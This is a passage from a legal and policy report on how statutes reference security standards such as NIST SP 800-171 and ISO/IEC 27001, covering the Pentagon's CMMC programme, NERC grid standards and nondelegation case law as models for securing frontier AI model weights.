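On 2 May 2024, twelve days before NIST published Revision 3, the Pentagon issued a class deviation, a memorandum that replaces a standard clause for a class of contracts. It took effect the same day. The new clause requires Revision 2 rather than whichever version is in effect, according to ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*. The deviation remains in force until the Pentagon rescinds it, according to Mondaq's *DoD Issues Class Deviation Delaying DFARS Implementation of Upcoming NIST SP 800-171* (2024).

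The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *“Miss Me with Rev. 3,” Says DoD* (2024) that the Pentagon had until then read the undated reference as requiring the most current revision. Without the deviation, contractors bidding on new work in late May 2024 would have had to promise to implement a document NIST had just published. Unlike Ohio's law, the clause had no grace period.

According to Clark Hill's *DOD Issues Class Deviation Regarding Cyber Security Requirements* (2024), the Pentagon said it issued the deviation to give industry time to move to Revision 3 and itself time to align its own supporting mechanisms. Lockheed Martin, one of the largest contractors, calls the move "a significant undertaking for the industry" in *Cyber DFARS, NIST SP 800-171 and DOD’s “Just-in-Time” Class Deviation* (2024), which it wrote for its suppliers.

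Revision 3 has 97 requirements instead of 110, but it gives an assessor more to check. NIST combined some requirements and added others, and the number of assessment points rose from 320 to 390, according to Miller & Chevalier's *NIST Aims to Streamline Protection of Controlled Unclassified Information*, or from about three per requirement to about four. A legislator who compared only the number of requirements would wrongly conclude that NIST had relaxed the standard.

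Revision 3 also introduced blanks like those in SP 800-53. Where Revision 2 required companies to do something "periodically", Revision 3 often leaves a blank for a specific interval. GovWin's *NIST Finalizes Guidelines for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* describes the blanks as a way for organisations to adapt the requirements to their needs. The Pentagon published its own values for them in April 2025, almost a year after the deviation.

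In *Not So Fast, NIST* (2024), the law firm Wiley Rein described the deviation as the Pentagon retaking control over its cybersecurity requirements. The Pentagon had never permanently given up that control, because it wrote the clause and could change it. It did so in one day, with no vote and no period for public comment. A state legislature that had adopted "the current edition" would have had to pass a bill to do the same, possibly after the new edition had already taken effect.

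The change was easy to make, but it left the published regulation misleading. The deviation was meant to cover a transition, but it was still in force in December 2026, more than two and a half years later. By then contractors were following a revision that NIST had replaced. The standard clause, as published in September 2026, still required the version in effect at the time of solicitation. A small company that read only the published regulation would conclude that it had to follow Revision 3, and would need to find a separate memorandum to learn otherwise. SP 800-171 is free to read, but the public cannot learn from it which edition is legally binding.

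### Certification under a dated edition

Until 2025, the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors to judge their own compliance. Its inspector general reported in July 2019 that contractors it audited did not consistently implement controls such as multi-factor login, although the clause had required all of them by the end of 2017.

The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires contractors to prove their security before they win a contract. According to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026), the Pentagon introduced the programme in 2020 with five levels, cut them to three in 2021, and spent most of the next three years writing the regulations.

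Level 1 has 15 basic requirements from general federal contract rules, and Level 2 has the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, Revision 2. Level 3 adds 24 requirements from SP 800-172, a supplement NIST wrote to defend against more dangerous attackers.

The programme's main regulation, which the Pentagon published in October 2024, incorporates dated editions of both NIST documents, as the rule binding federal agencies to fixed editions requires. The contract clause is also in the Code of Federal Regulations but refers to SP 800-171 without a date, perhaps because it takes effect only through the contracts that companies sign. If the Pentagon had let the clause move to Revision 3, a contractor would have had to implement one revision and pass an assessment against another.

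The Pentagon would have to amend the regulation to adopt Revision 3 for certification, but it would only have to rescind the deviation to adopt it in the clause. To change both together, it would have to start with the amendment, which is slower. A proposed rule for contractors across the federal government is moving toward Revision 3, according to NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* (2026). A company that sold to both the Pentagon and a civilian agency could then have to follow two different revisions, which is the inconsistency that moving references are supposed to prevent.

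The Pentagon planned to introduce certification in four phases over three years. The table follows the schedule in MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026).

| Phase | Planned start | What it adds | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2025 | Self-assessment at Level 1 or Level 2 | In force |
| 2 | November 2026 | Certification at Level 2 by an outside assessor, for applicable contracts | Suspended |
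| 3 | 2027 | Certification at Level 3 | Suspended |
| 4 | 2028 | All applicable requirements in every contract award | Suspended |

### The suspension of outside assessments

The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced that the Pentagon was suspending Phase 2 on 13 July 2026, four months before its start. (The administration uses that name for the Department of Defense, although Congress has not changed it.) The Pentagon argued that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work, and it appointed a task force to review the programme within 60 days.

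In its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), the Department of War told contracting officers to remove the suspended requirements from new and existing contracts but kept Revision 2 as the baseline. Level 3 assessments were also dropped, according to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*. In late 2026, contractors must therefore meet Revision 2 and assess themselves, and the government inspects only selected companies.

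Small contractors had a strong case about cost. Lyndon Lattie, whose company SmartCert has five employees, told a House subcommittee on 18 November that preparing for and passing a Level 2 assessment would cost just under $200,000, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. That is about $40,000 per employee. For an AI developer at the state laws' revenue threshold, the same amount would be about 0.04% of annual revenue. A full assessment of a frontier developer would cost far more, but the argument that outside assessment drives companies out of the market does not apply to AI developers with that much revenue.

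The shortage of assessors may be more relevant. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), a trade association, supported the pause partly because there were too few assessment companies to meet demand, which raised prices. Illinois may have similar trouble finding auditors who understand training clusters.

Skadden's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) describes seven questions that the Pentagon asked industry, including which controls meaningfully reduce risk and which cost too much for little benefit. The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Over half supported the pause. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that the programme should be more dynamic and rely less on assessments at a single point in time. Relying on one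 assessment is a weakness when the certificate is valid for three years, since a company's security can decline soon after the assessor leaves.

However, the programme's accreditation body, The Cyber AB, told the Pentagon that its private, market-based approach was "the converse of bureaucracy", though it accepted that the Pentagon could reduce duplicate paperwork and cost. It has an interest in keeping outside assessments, as the contractors do in avoiding them.

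Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force has outlined several short- and medium-term steps. Lattie told the subcommittee that the task force had found clearer marking of controlled information to be the best way to reduce the number of companies bearing these costs. At the same hearing, contractors complained that unclear markings force them to protect whole packages of data when only a small part is sensitive. It would be easier to specify what to protect in a law on model weights, provided the law also covered checkpoints and other copies.

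### Compliance when nobody inspects

The best evidence on self-assessment comes from cases that the government later checked. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes a settlement that the Justice Department announced on 3 November 2026 with two related aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. The government alleged that between January 2018 and October 2024 they billed for work while knowing that they did not meet their contracts' security terms. It alleged missing security plans, inaccurate self-assessments, incomplete controls from SP 800-171 and SP 800-53, and a cloud provider without the required protection. The case settled without a trial, so no court found the allegations true.

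The government relied on the False Claims Act, which lets it recover money from companies that knowingly bill it on false terms. The contractors had promised to follow a standard, so the government could sue over the broken promise without proving that anyone had exploited it, and its allegations did not identify a cyberattack or data breach. The sum is thirteen times California's maximum fine for a single violation of its frontier AI law. But if the allegations were accurate, self-assessment had let serious gaps last for almost seven years.

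Even a series of cases does not show how common such gaps are, because the government chooses which companies to pursue and careful companies are not sued. The inspector general's audit is better evidence that poor compliance was widespread before certification, though it also covered a small number of contractors.

The suspension is a rough test of what contractors do without a deadline. In a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, 78.2% of respondents were continuing toward certification or already had it at Level 2, while 21.9% had delayed or slowed their efforts, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). Redspin sells these assessments, and companies that care about certification are probably more likely to answer its survey, so the 78.2% figure may be too high.

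The survey also suggests that subcontractors have a reason other than good intentions to get certified. Only 10.6% of subcontractors said that the large companies above them had paused certification requirements, and 23.3% of those large companies were relaxing them. A subcontractor that wants to keep its customers still has to get certified. The Pentagon is one of the few customers large enough to put similar pressure on a frontier developer.

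### SP 800-172 and attackers working for states

SP 800-171 protects information against ordinary attackers. In 2021, NIST published SP 800-172 for programmes that attract more capable attackers. It adds 35 requirements aimed at advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and well-funded groups, often working for states, that stay inside a network for months or years. These requirements apply only when an agency specifies them in a contract.

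The supplement is based on the assumption that such attackers will sometimes get in. To limit the damage, it calls for isolating parts of the system, searching for intruders who have evaded detection, and testing defences with simulated attacks. It also requires two authorised people for critical or sensitive operations.

Level 3 of CMMC includes only 24 of the 35 requirements in NIST SP 800-172 and, like NIST's high baseline, omits two-person approval. Unlike the SL5 Standard, neither SP 800-171 nor SP 800-172 caps outgoing data.

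Officials buying for a particular project can require more. Under the 2026 class deviation, they decide whether equipment needs protection against nearby spies reading the signals it emits. If it does, they supply a standard for the contract, and the deviation gives one from 1992 as an example. Officials can adapt the requirement to each purchase, but a developer with several government customers might receive several different standards.

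The suspension removed Level 3 from solicitations at least a year before it would have become routine. New contracts therefore don't include the level meant to defend against state attackers, and the remaining rules suit a machine shop better than a company whose model weights a foreign intelligence service wants.

### Section 1513 and model weights

Congress addressed AI more directly in section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025. The section (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025) directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI that the Pentagon acquires. It defines the covered technology to include "numerical parameters (including model weights)", source code, training data, details of the methods used to develop the system, and software for testing whether the system is trustworthy.

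That definition closes the main gap in the contract clause because it covers weights even if they contain no military information. It applies to an AI system "acquired by the Department of Defense" and all components involved in developing and deploying it. If the Pentagon bought only access to a model on the developer's servers, the developer might argue that the Pentagon had acquired a service, not the system. The Pentagon could reply that Congress included companies that merely host the technology and listed weights among its components. A regulation should settle this question before it reaches court.

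Even on the broad reading, the section would not cover the weights of a more capable model that a developer had not sold to the Pentagon, although a thief would want those weights more.

The framework must cover insider threats, supply chains, tampering, and the exposure or theft of AI systems, among other subjects. It must give priority to the most capable systems, and its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's most sensitive computers. The section also requires security proportionate to the danger that theft or tampering would create. This fixes a weakness of SP 800-53's impact ratings, which a private developer could base mostly on the harm to itself.

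The framework must, to the extent feasible, draw on existing documents, "including the NIST Special Publication 800 series", and extend existing Pentagon programmes such as CMMC. It does not specify a document, revision or control within the series, which includes SP 800-53, SP 800-171, SP 800-172 and the draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239. The planned NIST overlay for AI developers would fall outside the series if NIST publishes it as NISTIR 8605C. Because the text says "including", the Pentagon could still use that overlay or RAND's security levels.

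The framework does not bind companies until the Pentagon acts. After developing it, the Pentagon must amend its procurement regulations, "or take other similar action", to make contractors implement the framework's practices. Requirements must be narrowly tailored to what each company does, so a company that only stores a model might have different duties from one that trains it. The Pentagon also has to weigh the benefits against how much the requirements would slow AI development. A company that found an isolated network too burdensome would probably cite that provision.

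The section sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It requires only that the Pentagon update the congressional defence committees within 180 days, which Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026) calculates as 16 June 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a framework by December 2026, but work may have advanced further in private because the section does not require it to publish the update.

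Crowell & Moring point out that CMMC itself began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2020 and took years to come into effect. It reached contracts in November 2025, almost six years later. At the same pace, security rules under section 1513 would reach contracts around the end of 2031. They could come sooner, because the Pentagon now has a programme to build on, but it suspended that programme's outside assessments less than a month after the update was due. It must now extend a framework whose future it hasn't decided. If it adds AI requirements to CMMC without first amending the programme's regulation, it will also be building on Revision 2.

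### The export rule of January 2025

The Commerce Department instead used its control over exports. On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, its Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule expanded licensing for advanced AI chips and, for the first time, controlled the export of model weights. The weight controls covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold the state laws use, and excluded models whose weights anyone can download.

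The rule gave the United States and 18 close allies the easiest terms and limited how many advanced chips most other countries could receive. Companies that accepted security and reporting conditions could obtain a general authorisation to build data centres abroad instead of applying for each shipment.

Those conditions drew on the American government's security standards, including FedRAMP High, the baseline for cloud services that handle the government's most sensitive unclassified data. A foreign data centre would have had to meet a standard written for American agencies. The requirements of FedRAMP High also change. In 2023, for example, FedRAMP moved them from Revision 4 of SP 800-53 to Revision 5. If a condition names the level without a date or revision, an operator is left unsure whether a later change by FedRAMP also changes the terms of its export authorisation.

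FedRAMP High would have considerably improved the security of an ordinary commercial data centre. But it has largely the same limits as SP 800-53's high baseline, and it is only one of many measures in RAND's benchmark for SL4.

Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It promised a replacement.

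Neither reason was an objection to protecting model weights or to using FedRAMP High as the standard. The security conditions were withdrawn because they were part of a wider system of chip limits that the new administration opposed. A separate rule on weight security might have survived, but fewer companies would have accepted its conditions, because it would not have offered data centre operators the chips they wanted.

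### Companies that want neither a contract nor a licence

The Pentagon can refuse to buy from a company with poor security, and the Commerce Department can refuse to let it export. Neither power covers a developer that doesn't want a Pentagon contract or permission to export. A company that trained a model in Virginia, kept every copy of the weights there and sold access only to private customers would have no duty under the contract clause or section 1513. The export rule would not have required it to secure the weights against theft either, because they never left the country.

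The limit matters less if the government is an attractive customer. Crowell & Moring expect the Pentagon's AI rules to influence the wider market and perhaps become a de facto industry standard. That is plausible for a company that runs one network for all its customers. But a large developer could build a separate environment for the Pentagon and protect the copy of the model weights there to a high standard, while the original weights stayed on an ordinary training cluster. Section 1513 could prevent this, since its definition includes components used in development, but only if the eventual contract rules also apply to the training cluster.

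A condition on a contract or licence is also easier to impose on a company than a general duty, because the company accepts it in exchange for something and so has less reason to challenge the choice of standard in court. But its force depends on how much the company wants the contract or licence. If the requirements cost more than a contract is worth, a developer can decline to bid. To avoid requirements in a frontier AI law, it would have to stop developing frontier models or leave the state's jurisdiction.

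## Power-grid cybersecurity standards written by a private body

A private organisation writes the cybersecurity standards for the American power grid, and a federal agency approves them. Companies that run significant parts of the high-voltage grid must then follow them, and cannot opt out by turning down a contract or a licence.

Congress created this arrangement after a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Before that law, utilities had followed reliability rules voluntarily. Under section 215, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent federal agency, certifies one organisation to write and enforce mandatory rules. FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body that had written the voluntary rules.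 Most of NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards concern cybersecurity.

### What FERC can and cannot do

NERC must file every new or changed standard with FERC for approval. According to the U.S. Code (2014), FERC may approve a standard that is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest", and it must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise when judging the content. FERC can send a standard back or order NERC to propose a new or revised one on a particular subject, but it cannot write or edit the text itself.

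In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of the first 107 standards NERC proposed (*Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System*, 2007). FERC often approves a standard and orders improvements at the same time, so utilities have to follow the flawed version while NERC revises it.

NERC's *United States Mandatory Standards Subject to Enforcement* explains that a standard becomes enforceable on the date set in FERC's order. For a utility, this works like static incorporation, because a new version has no legal effect until FERC approves it. The standards are free to read on NERC's website.

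NERC also enforces the standards, with help from several regional bodies described in FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region*. They audit utilities and can fine them more than $1 million per violation per day. FERC can review any fine, and it can investigate and fine a utility itself. In January 2019 NERC proposed a $10 million penalty against an unnamed company for 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards. California's frontier AI law requires no audits and sets much lower fines.

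### From FERC's order to a binding duty

The table shows how long the process took for three CIP standards, giving the date FERC ordered the work and the dates of the later steps.

| Standard | FERC orders it | NERC files it | FERC approves it | Duty begins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP version 5 | January 2008 | January 2013 | November 2013 | July 2016 | 8 years 5 months |
| Supply chain (CIP-013) | July 2016 | September 2017 | October 2018 | October 2020 | 4 years 2 months |
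| Internal network monitoring (CIP-015) | January 2023 | June 2024 | June 2025 | October 2028 | 5 years 8 months |

FERC approved the first CIP standards in January 2008 and ordered many changes in the same document. NERC addressed the last of those changes in version 5. The total in the table overstates the harm because utilities were following earlier versions in the meantime.

The most important change was to stop letting each utility use its own method to decide which of its assets were critical, and therefore which systems the standards covered. In April 2009 NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, told utilities that only 31% of the companies answering a survey had identified at least one critical asset. Version 5 instead sorts systems into high, medium and low impact by fixed criteria, such as how much power a plant generates. A law that let AI developers rate their own systems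 under SP 800-53, or decide which of their models the SL5 Standard covers, would risk the same result.

NERC's text for version 5 also required companies, in 17 places, to carry out a requirement in a way that identified, assessed and corrected their own deficiencies. FERC thought this wording too vague to enforce. It approved version 5 anyway but ordered NERC to fix the wording, and accepted the corrected text in January 2016.

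The supply-chain standard, CIP-013, requires utilities to assess the security risks of their suppliers and to address them when buying equipment and software. FERC had asked for the standard to be written within a year. It was due to take effect in July 2020, but FERC postponed it for three months because of the pandemic. Attackers had begun sending tampered updates to customers of SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, that spring, before the standard was in force. CIP-013 might not have stopped the attack even if it had already applied.

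**Internal network monitoring.** CIP-015 requires utilities to watch traffic inside their protected networks, because an intruder who gets past the outer defences may otherwise go unnoticed. The Foundation for American Innovation identified a similar gap in AI training clusters. The date in the table applies to control centres, while other covered sites have until October 2030, more than seven years after FERC's order.

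Private drafting accounts for only part of the delay. For the two later standards, NERC took 14 and 17 months to write and file a text, and FERC took about a year to review each. The longest stage was the preparation time that FERC's orders gave utilities, 23 months for the supply-chain standard and 39 for network monitoring. If a government agency had written the same standards and allowed the same preparation time, the duties would still have started years after the order.

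Utilities need some of that time because they operate many scattered sites and keep equipment for decades. Frontier AI developers have fewer sites and replace their computers sooner, so a regulator could reasonably set them shorter deadlines for monitoring or two-person approval. Secure buildings and new chips would still take years.

In 2015 Congress gave the Secretary of Energy a separate power to issue binding orders to utilities once the President declares a grid security emergency. Each order expires after 15 days unless the Secretary renews it. A weight-security law that relied on a slow standards process would need a similar emergency power to use if, for example, intelligence agencies learned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in a widely used AI chip.

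### The federal objection to private delegation

FERC's approval also has a constitutional purpose. The US Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress and executive power to the President. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, federal courts do not let Congress hand either power to a private body that acts without government control. State constitutions separately limit state legislatures' power to adopt future editions of a standard.

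The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). A federal law let the largest coal producers, acting with representatives of the miners, fix wages and hours that every producer had to follow. The Court struck it down because it let private companies regulate others in the same business, whose interests might conflict with theirs. Congress then passed a new coal law under which boards of producers could only propose minimum prices, and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the commission.

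The Court returned to the subject in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for underserved areas, and a private company prepares the financial projections from which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) calculates how much each must pay. The Court upheld the arrangement because the FCC appointed the company's board, approved its budget and could change its figures, and the company made no policy. The Court said an agency may take recommendations from private parties as long as it "retains decision-making power".

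### The horse-racing cases

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 has tested this rule more severely. It gives a private non-profit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

At first the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the Act, even if it thought the rule unwise. When the Authority proposed rules on horseshoes, the FTC told people who objected that it had no power to question the Authority's policy. The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals held the Act unconstitutional in 2022 because the FTC lacked that power. Congress then gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits accepted that this fixed the rulemaking problem.

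They still disagree about enforcement. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) held for the Fifth Circuit on 11 June that the Act unlawfully lets the Authority investigate, search premises, impose fines and sue without the FTC's permission. The FTC can review a fine only after the Authority has imposed it. Duncan describes a woman whom the Authority's investigators questioned and whose barn they searched. The Authority fined her $55,000 and banned her from racing for 48 months. She settled, ending the case before the FTC had ruled on the penalty.

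The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Ohio, Michigan and Tennessee, had reached the opposite conclusion on 17 December 2025 in *State of Oklahoma v. United States*, holding that the FTC has "the final say" over the main rulemaking and enforcement provisions. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote for a unanimous court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The court relied on the FTC's power to review sanctions afresh and to limit the Authority's investigations by rule. Duncan answered that an agency cannot use a rule to take back powers that Congress gave to someone else.

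The courts therefore agree on the test for rulemaking. Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* quotes the Sixth Circuit's 2023 version, under which a private body may help an agency that keeps authority over the law but may not create law. The courts disagree about how early the public body must be able to step in when the private body investigates or punishes someone.

The Supreme Court may settle this. Oklahoma and its allies asked it on 15 May 2026 to review the Sixth Circuit's decision. As of late July, the docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026) listed 28 August as the deadline for the other side to respond. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*, from June, described the Court as likely to take up the dispute. The Eighth Circuit had not yet ruled again by then, and the Act remained in effect, apart from an injunction that protects Louisiana.

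NERC probably passes the test for rulemaking. No standard binds anyone until FERC approves it, and FERC judges whether the standard serves the public interest, a much broader question than the one the FTC first had to answer. FERC cannot change the text of a standard, as the FCC and now the FTC can, and a utility could object on that ground. But FERC can refuse a standard and order a different one, so NERC can't impose a policy that FERC rejects.

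NERC's enforcement is more open to constitutional challenge, because its auditors can open an inspection without asking FERC. In NERC's favour, FERC can enforce the standards itself. Duncan relied on a similar power to distinguish the horse-racing Authority from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, can investigate and sue on its own and can revoke FINRA's role. Duncan expressed no opinion on whether FINRA's arrangement is constitutional, so the comparison only partly supports NERC.

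### Three AI statutes under the test

If Congress tried to protect model weights by naming an outside standard, the outcome would depend mainly on who decided whether each new edition would bind developers.

**ISO/IEC 27001 as revised.** A statute might say that a developer "shall conform to ISO/IEC 27001, as ISO and IEC revise it from time to time". Each new edition would then become law without review by any public body. Two private organisations would decide what it said, and employees of a developer's competitors might sit on the committee that wrote it. This version is the most likely of the three to fail. Its defenders could argue that ISO and IEC write for organisations of every kind and do not single out AI developers, an argument that has persuaded some state courts. But the test in the Supreme Court's cases is whether an agency controls the private body, and no agency would control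 ISO or IEC.

Requiring developers to hold a certificate would also create an enforcement problem, because a developer refused one by a private certification company would be breaking federal law without any official having examined its security. Congress could fix both problems by having an agency designate each edition of the standard and hear appeals against refusals.

If a statute adopts SP 800-53 as NIST revises it, the doctrine on private bodies does not apply, because NIST is part of the Commerce Department. Congress must instead give the agency an "intelligible principle", a standard to guide its choices. The Supreme Court rarely strikes down a law for lacking one, but a bare reference to SP 800-53 would come unusually close, because it would give NIST no goal for revisions that also bind private companies. Congress could greatly reduce the risk by adding one sentence, such as a direction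 to choose controls that prevent the theft of model weights at a reasonable cost.

Congress could instead require developers to follow a private body's weight-security standard "in each edition that the Secretary of Commerce approves". This is close to section 215 and is the safest way to use a private text. But if the Secretary had to approve every edition that was consistent with the statute, the law would repeat the original mistake in the horse-racing Act. The Secretary should be able to reject an edition for being too weak or too expensive.

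Congress might also let an edition take effect if the Secretary does not act within a fixed period, as it did for toy safety. The FCC case suggests this is permissible. Under the FCC's rules, the private company's figures count as approved if the agency does not act within 14 days, but the Court still found that the FCC was in control.

Until the Supreme Court resolves the dispute over enforcement, a cautious Congress would leave searches, fines and lawsuits to the Secretary's own staff. Private auditors could still examine a developer's security and report their findings, as long as an official decided whether to act. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verification organisations would raise the same issue if their findings alone could put a developer in breach.

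### RAND's models for AI security

Mitch and colleagues compared four approaches. The first three differ in who would run the security regime, and the last has no regime. The table gives the full ratings. In the last column, "high" means little burden on industry.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Spares industry from burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | Low |
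| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

Under the government-enforced model, Congress would create an "AI Safety and Security Institute" in the Commerce Department. Developers of high-risk models would register them, assess themselves and submit a security plan. The institute would assign each developer to a tier, inspect it, and have government testers try to break in. It could fine developers or suspend their operations. Its requirements would draw on NIST standards, if NIST had written suitable ones, and would include protection against nation-states. This approach is rated highly because it would cover every high-risk developer and have the strongest legal authority, but that breadth would make it costly for industry.

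Authorisation for federal use would extend FedRAMP to AI developers. It would apply only to companies that wanted government customers, and strict requirements might drive some of those companies away.

The industry-led model most resembles NERC. A consortium would have committees for standards, disputes and compliance, outside auditors would examine members, and a public registry would list the certified companies. The consortium could suspend a member's certificate but could not fine a company that never joined. Mitch and colleagues expected the consortium to choose lenient requirements to avoid discouraging companies from joining. They also thought that developers might follow rules more sincerely if they had helped write them, and that people who run these systems would know which controls work.

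Under Section 215, a private body drafts the standards, as in the industry-led model, but compliance is compulsory, as in the government-enforced one. A utility that dislikes a standard cannot opt out, which removes RAND's main reason for expecting leniency. Drafters may still have an interest in keeping requirements cheap. RAND did not rate this kind of hybrid, so its ratings do not show whether a body like NERC would do better or worse for AI than a government institute.

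As Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, California's SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certification would have given a developer a defence in some lawsuits. Each organisation would have worked from its own plan for reducing risk. That could encourage experiments, but certifiers might also compete for customers by requiring less of them, whereas NERC has no competitors.

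### Industry's interest and the regulator's knowledge

The objection to a NERC for AI is that the companies it regulates would write the rules. The record on the grid gives this some support. Under the early standards, most utilities in NERC's survey said they had no critical assets, and NERC's text for version 5 included a requirement too vague to enforce. Utilities and their customers vote on draft standards, which need a two-thirds majority in a ballot weighted by type of member. A utility that expects a proposal to be expensive can vote against it or press for softer wording.

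Defenders of this arrangement reply that FERC could not have written better standards alone. Utilities know which old control devices will fail if a security scanner probes them, and a mistaken rule could cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Congress accepted this argument when it told FERC to give weight to NERC's expertise. An agency writing standards for training clusters would face the same difficulty, since the people who understand them mostly work for AI developers and their suppliers, and few government salaries could attract many of them.

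The grid examples support both sides, because in each one someone outside the regulated companies corrected the problem. Assante worked for NERC, whose board is independent of the utilities, and FERC caught the vague wording. Private drafting worked tolerably well when a capable public reviewer read the drafts closely, but it would be a poor way to make up for an agency that had no experts.

Voting power would also be harder to balance among AI developers than among utilities. NERC's voters include large and small utilities, generators, big customers and state regulators. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and two or three of them could dominate a ballot. They might agree on weak rules, or on rules so expensive that a smaller rival could not comply, which is close to what the Supreme Court objected to in *Carter Coal*. Utilities can usually recover approved security costs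 through regulated prices, but AI developers have no such guarantee, so their staff would have a stronger reason to resist expensive controls.

To prevent this kind of conflict, the horse-racing Act bars people with a financial interest in the horses it covers, along with their employees and close relatives, from the Authority's board. Duncan relied on these restrictions when rejecting the claim that the Act let competitors regulate one another. A weight-security body could let engineers from AI companies draft controls while barring those companies' employees and shareholders from the board that adopts them. The SL5 Task Force, whose contributors include security chiefs from the leading developers, would have to separate drafting from adoption before a statute could safely rely on it.

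Congress could also let an AI regulator write a temporary standard if the private body missed a deadline or kept proposing weak text, a power that FERC lacks. The temporary standard would apply until the regulator approved a better one. This would give the drafters a reason to finish on time and make the statute easier to defend in court, because the regulator could change the rules itself. The EU's AI Act contains a version of this power in its common specifications.

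## Lawsuits over free access to standards that have become law

Anyone can read NERC's power-grid standards on its website, but many other private standards bodies sell theirs. When a law names a standard that is sold, people may have to pay to find out what the law requires. Courts in the United States and the European Union have increasingly sided with people seeking free access, but their rulings would only partly cover a frontier AI law that named ISO/IEC 27001.

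The price of ISO/IEC 27001 is small for a company. The reseller GRC Solutions' page *ISO/IEC 27001 2022 Standard* listed it at $149 in August 2026, or about $8 a page. ISO charged CHF 124 in May 2023. In June 2026 ISO's *Information security* listed it with a guide for small businesses at CHF 179. ISO charged CHF 546 for a set of four standards, which adds guidance on controls and risk and the vocabulary that ISO/IEC 27001 uses for its definitions.

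NIST publishes its documents for free, and American law grants no copyright in works that federal officials write as part of their jobs. Anyone in the United States can therefore reprint SP 800-53, annotate it or build on it, as the SL5 Task Force did in its overlay. The task force would have needed permission from ISO and IEC to do the same with Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001.

### Who should pay for the drafting

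Critics of paid standards argue that people should be able to read the law because courts presume they know it. Someone who cannot read a rule cannot tell whether a company is breaking it, or ask legislators to change it. *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, makes this argument on behalf of journalists, who report on whether companies and officials follow safety rules.

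Standards bodies reply that sales pay for the drafting. ASTM, which wrote the toy safety standard that Congress adopted, gets about 70% of its revenue from selling its standards. It puts each one through several rounds of voting and peer review and reconsiders it every five years. Governments get this work for free. Keith Kupferschmid of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, warns of a "grave risk" that standards bodies will be unable to maintain the quality of their standards without effective copyright protection, according to IPWatchdog's *As ‘Pro Codes Act’ is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats* (2026).

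The 70% figure covers all of ASTM's standards, including those no government has adopted, so it doesn't show how much ASTM would lose if only the adopted ones became free. But a standards body that did lose much of its income would have to replace it, perhaps by charging the companies on its committees more. That would make it more dependent on the companies its standards govern.

### Georgia's official code

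The U.S. Supreme Court came closest to the question in *Georgia et al. v. Public.Resource.Org, Inc.* (2020), a case about a state's own publication. Georgia's official code prints notes under each statute, such as summaries of court decisions and attorney general opinions. The publisher LexisNexis drafted the notes under contract for a state commission, which held any copyright. The statutes alone were free online, but a printed set of the full code cost $412. Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that publishes legal materials, posted the full code without permission, and the state sued.

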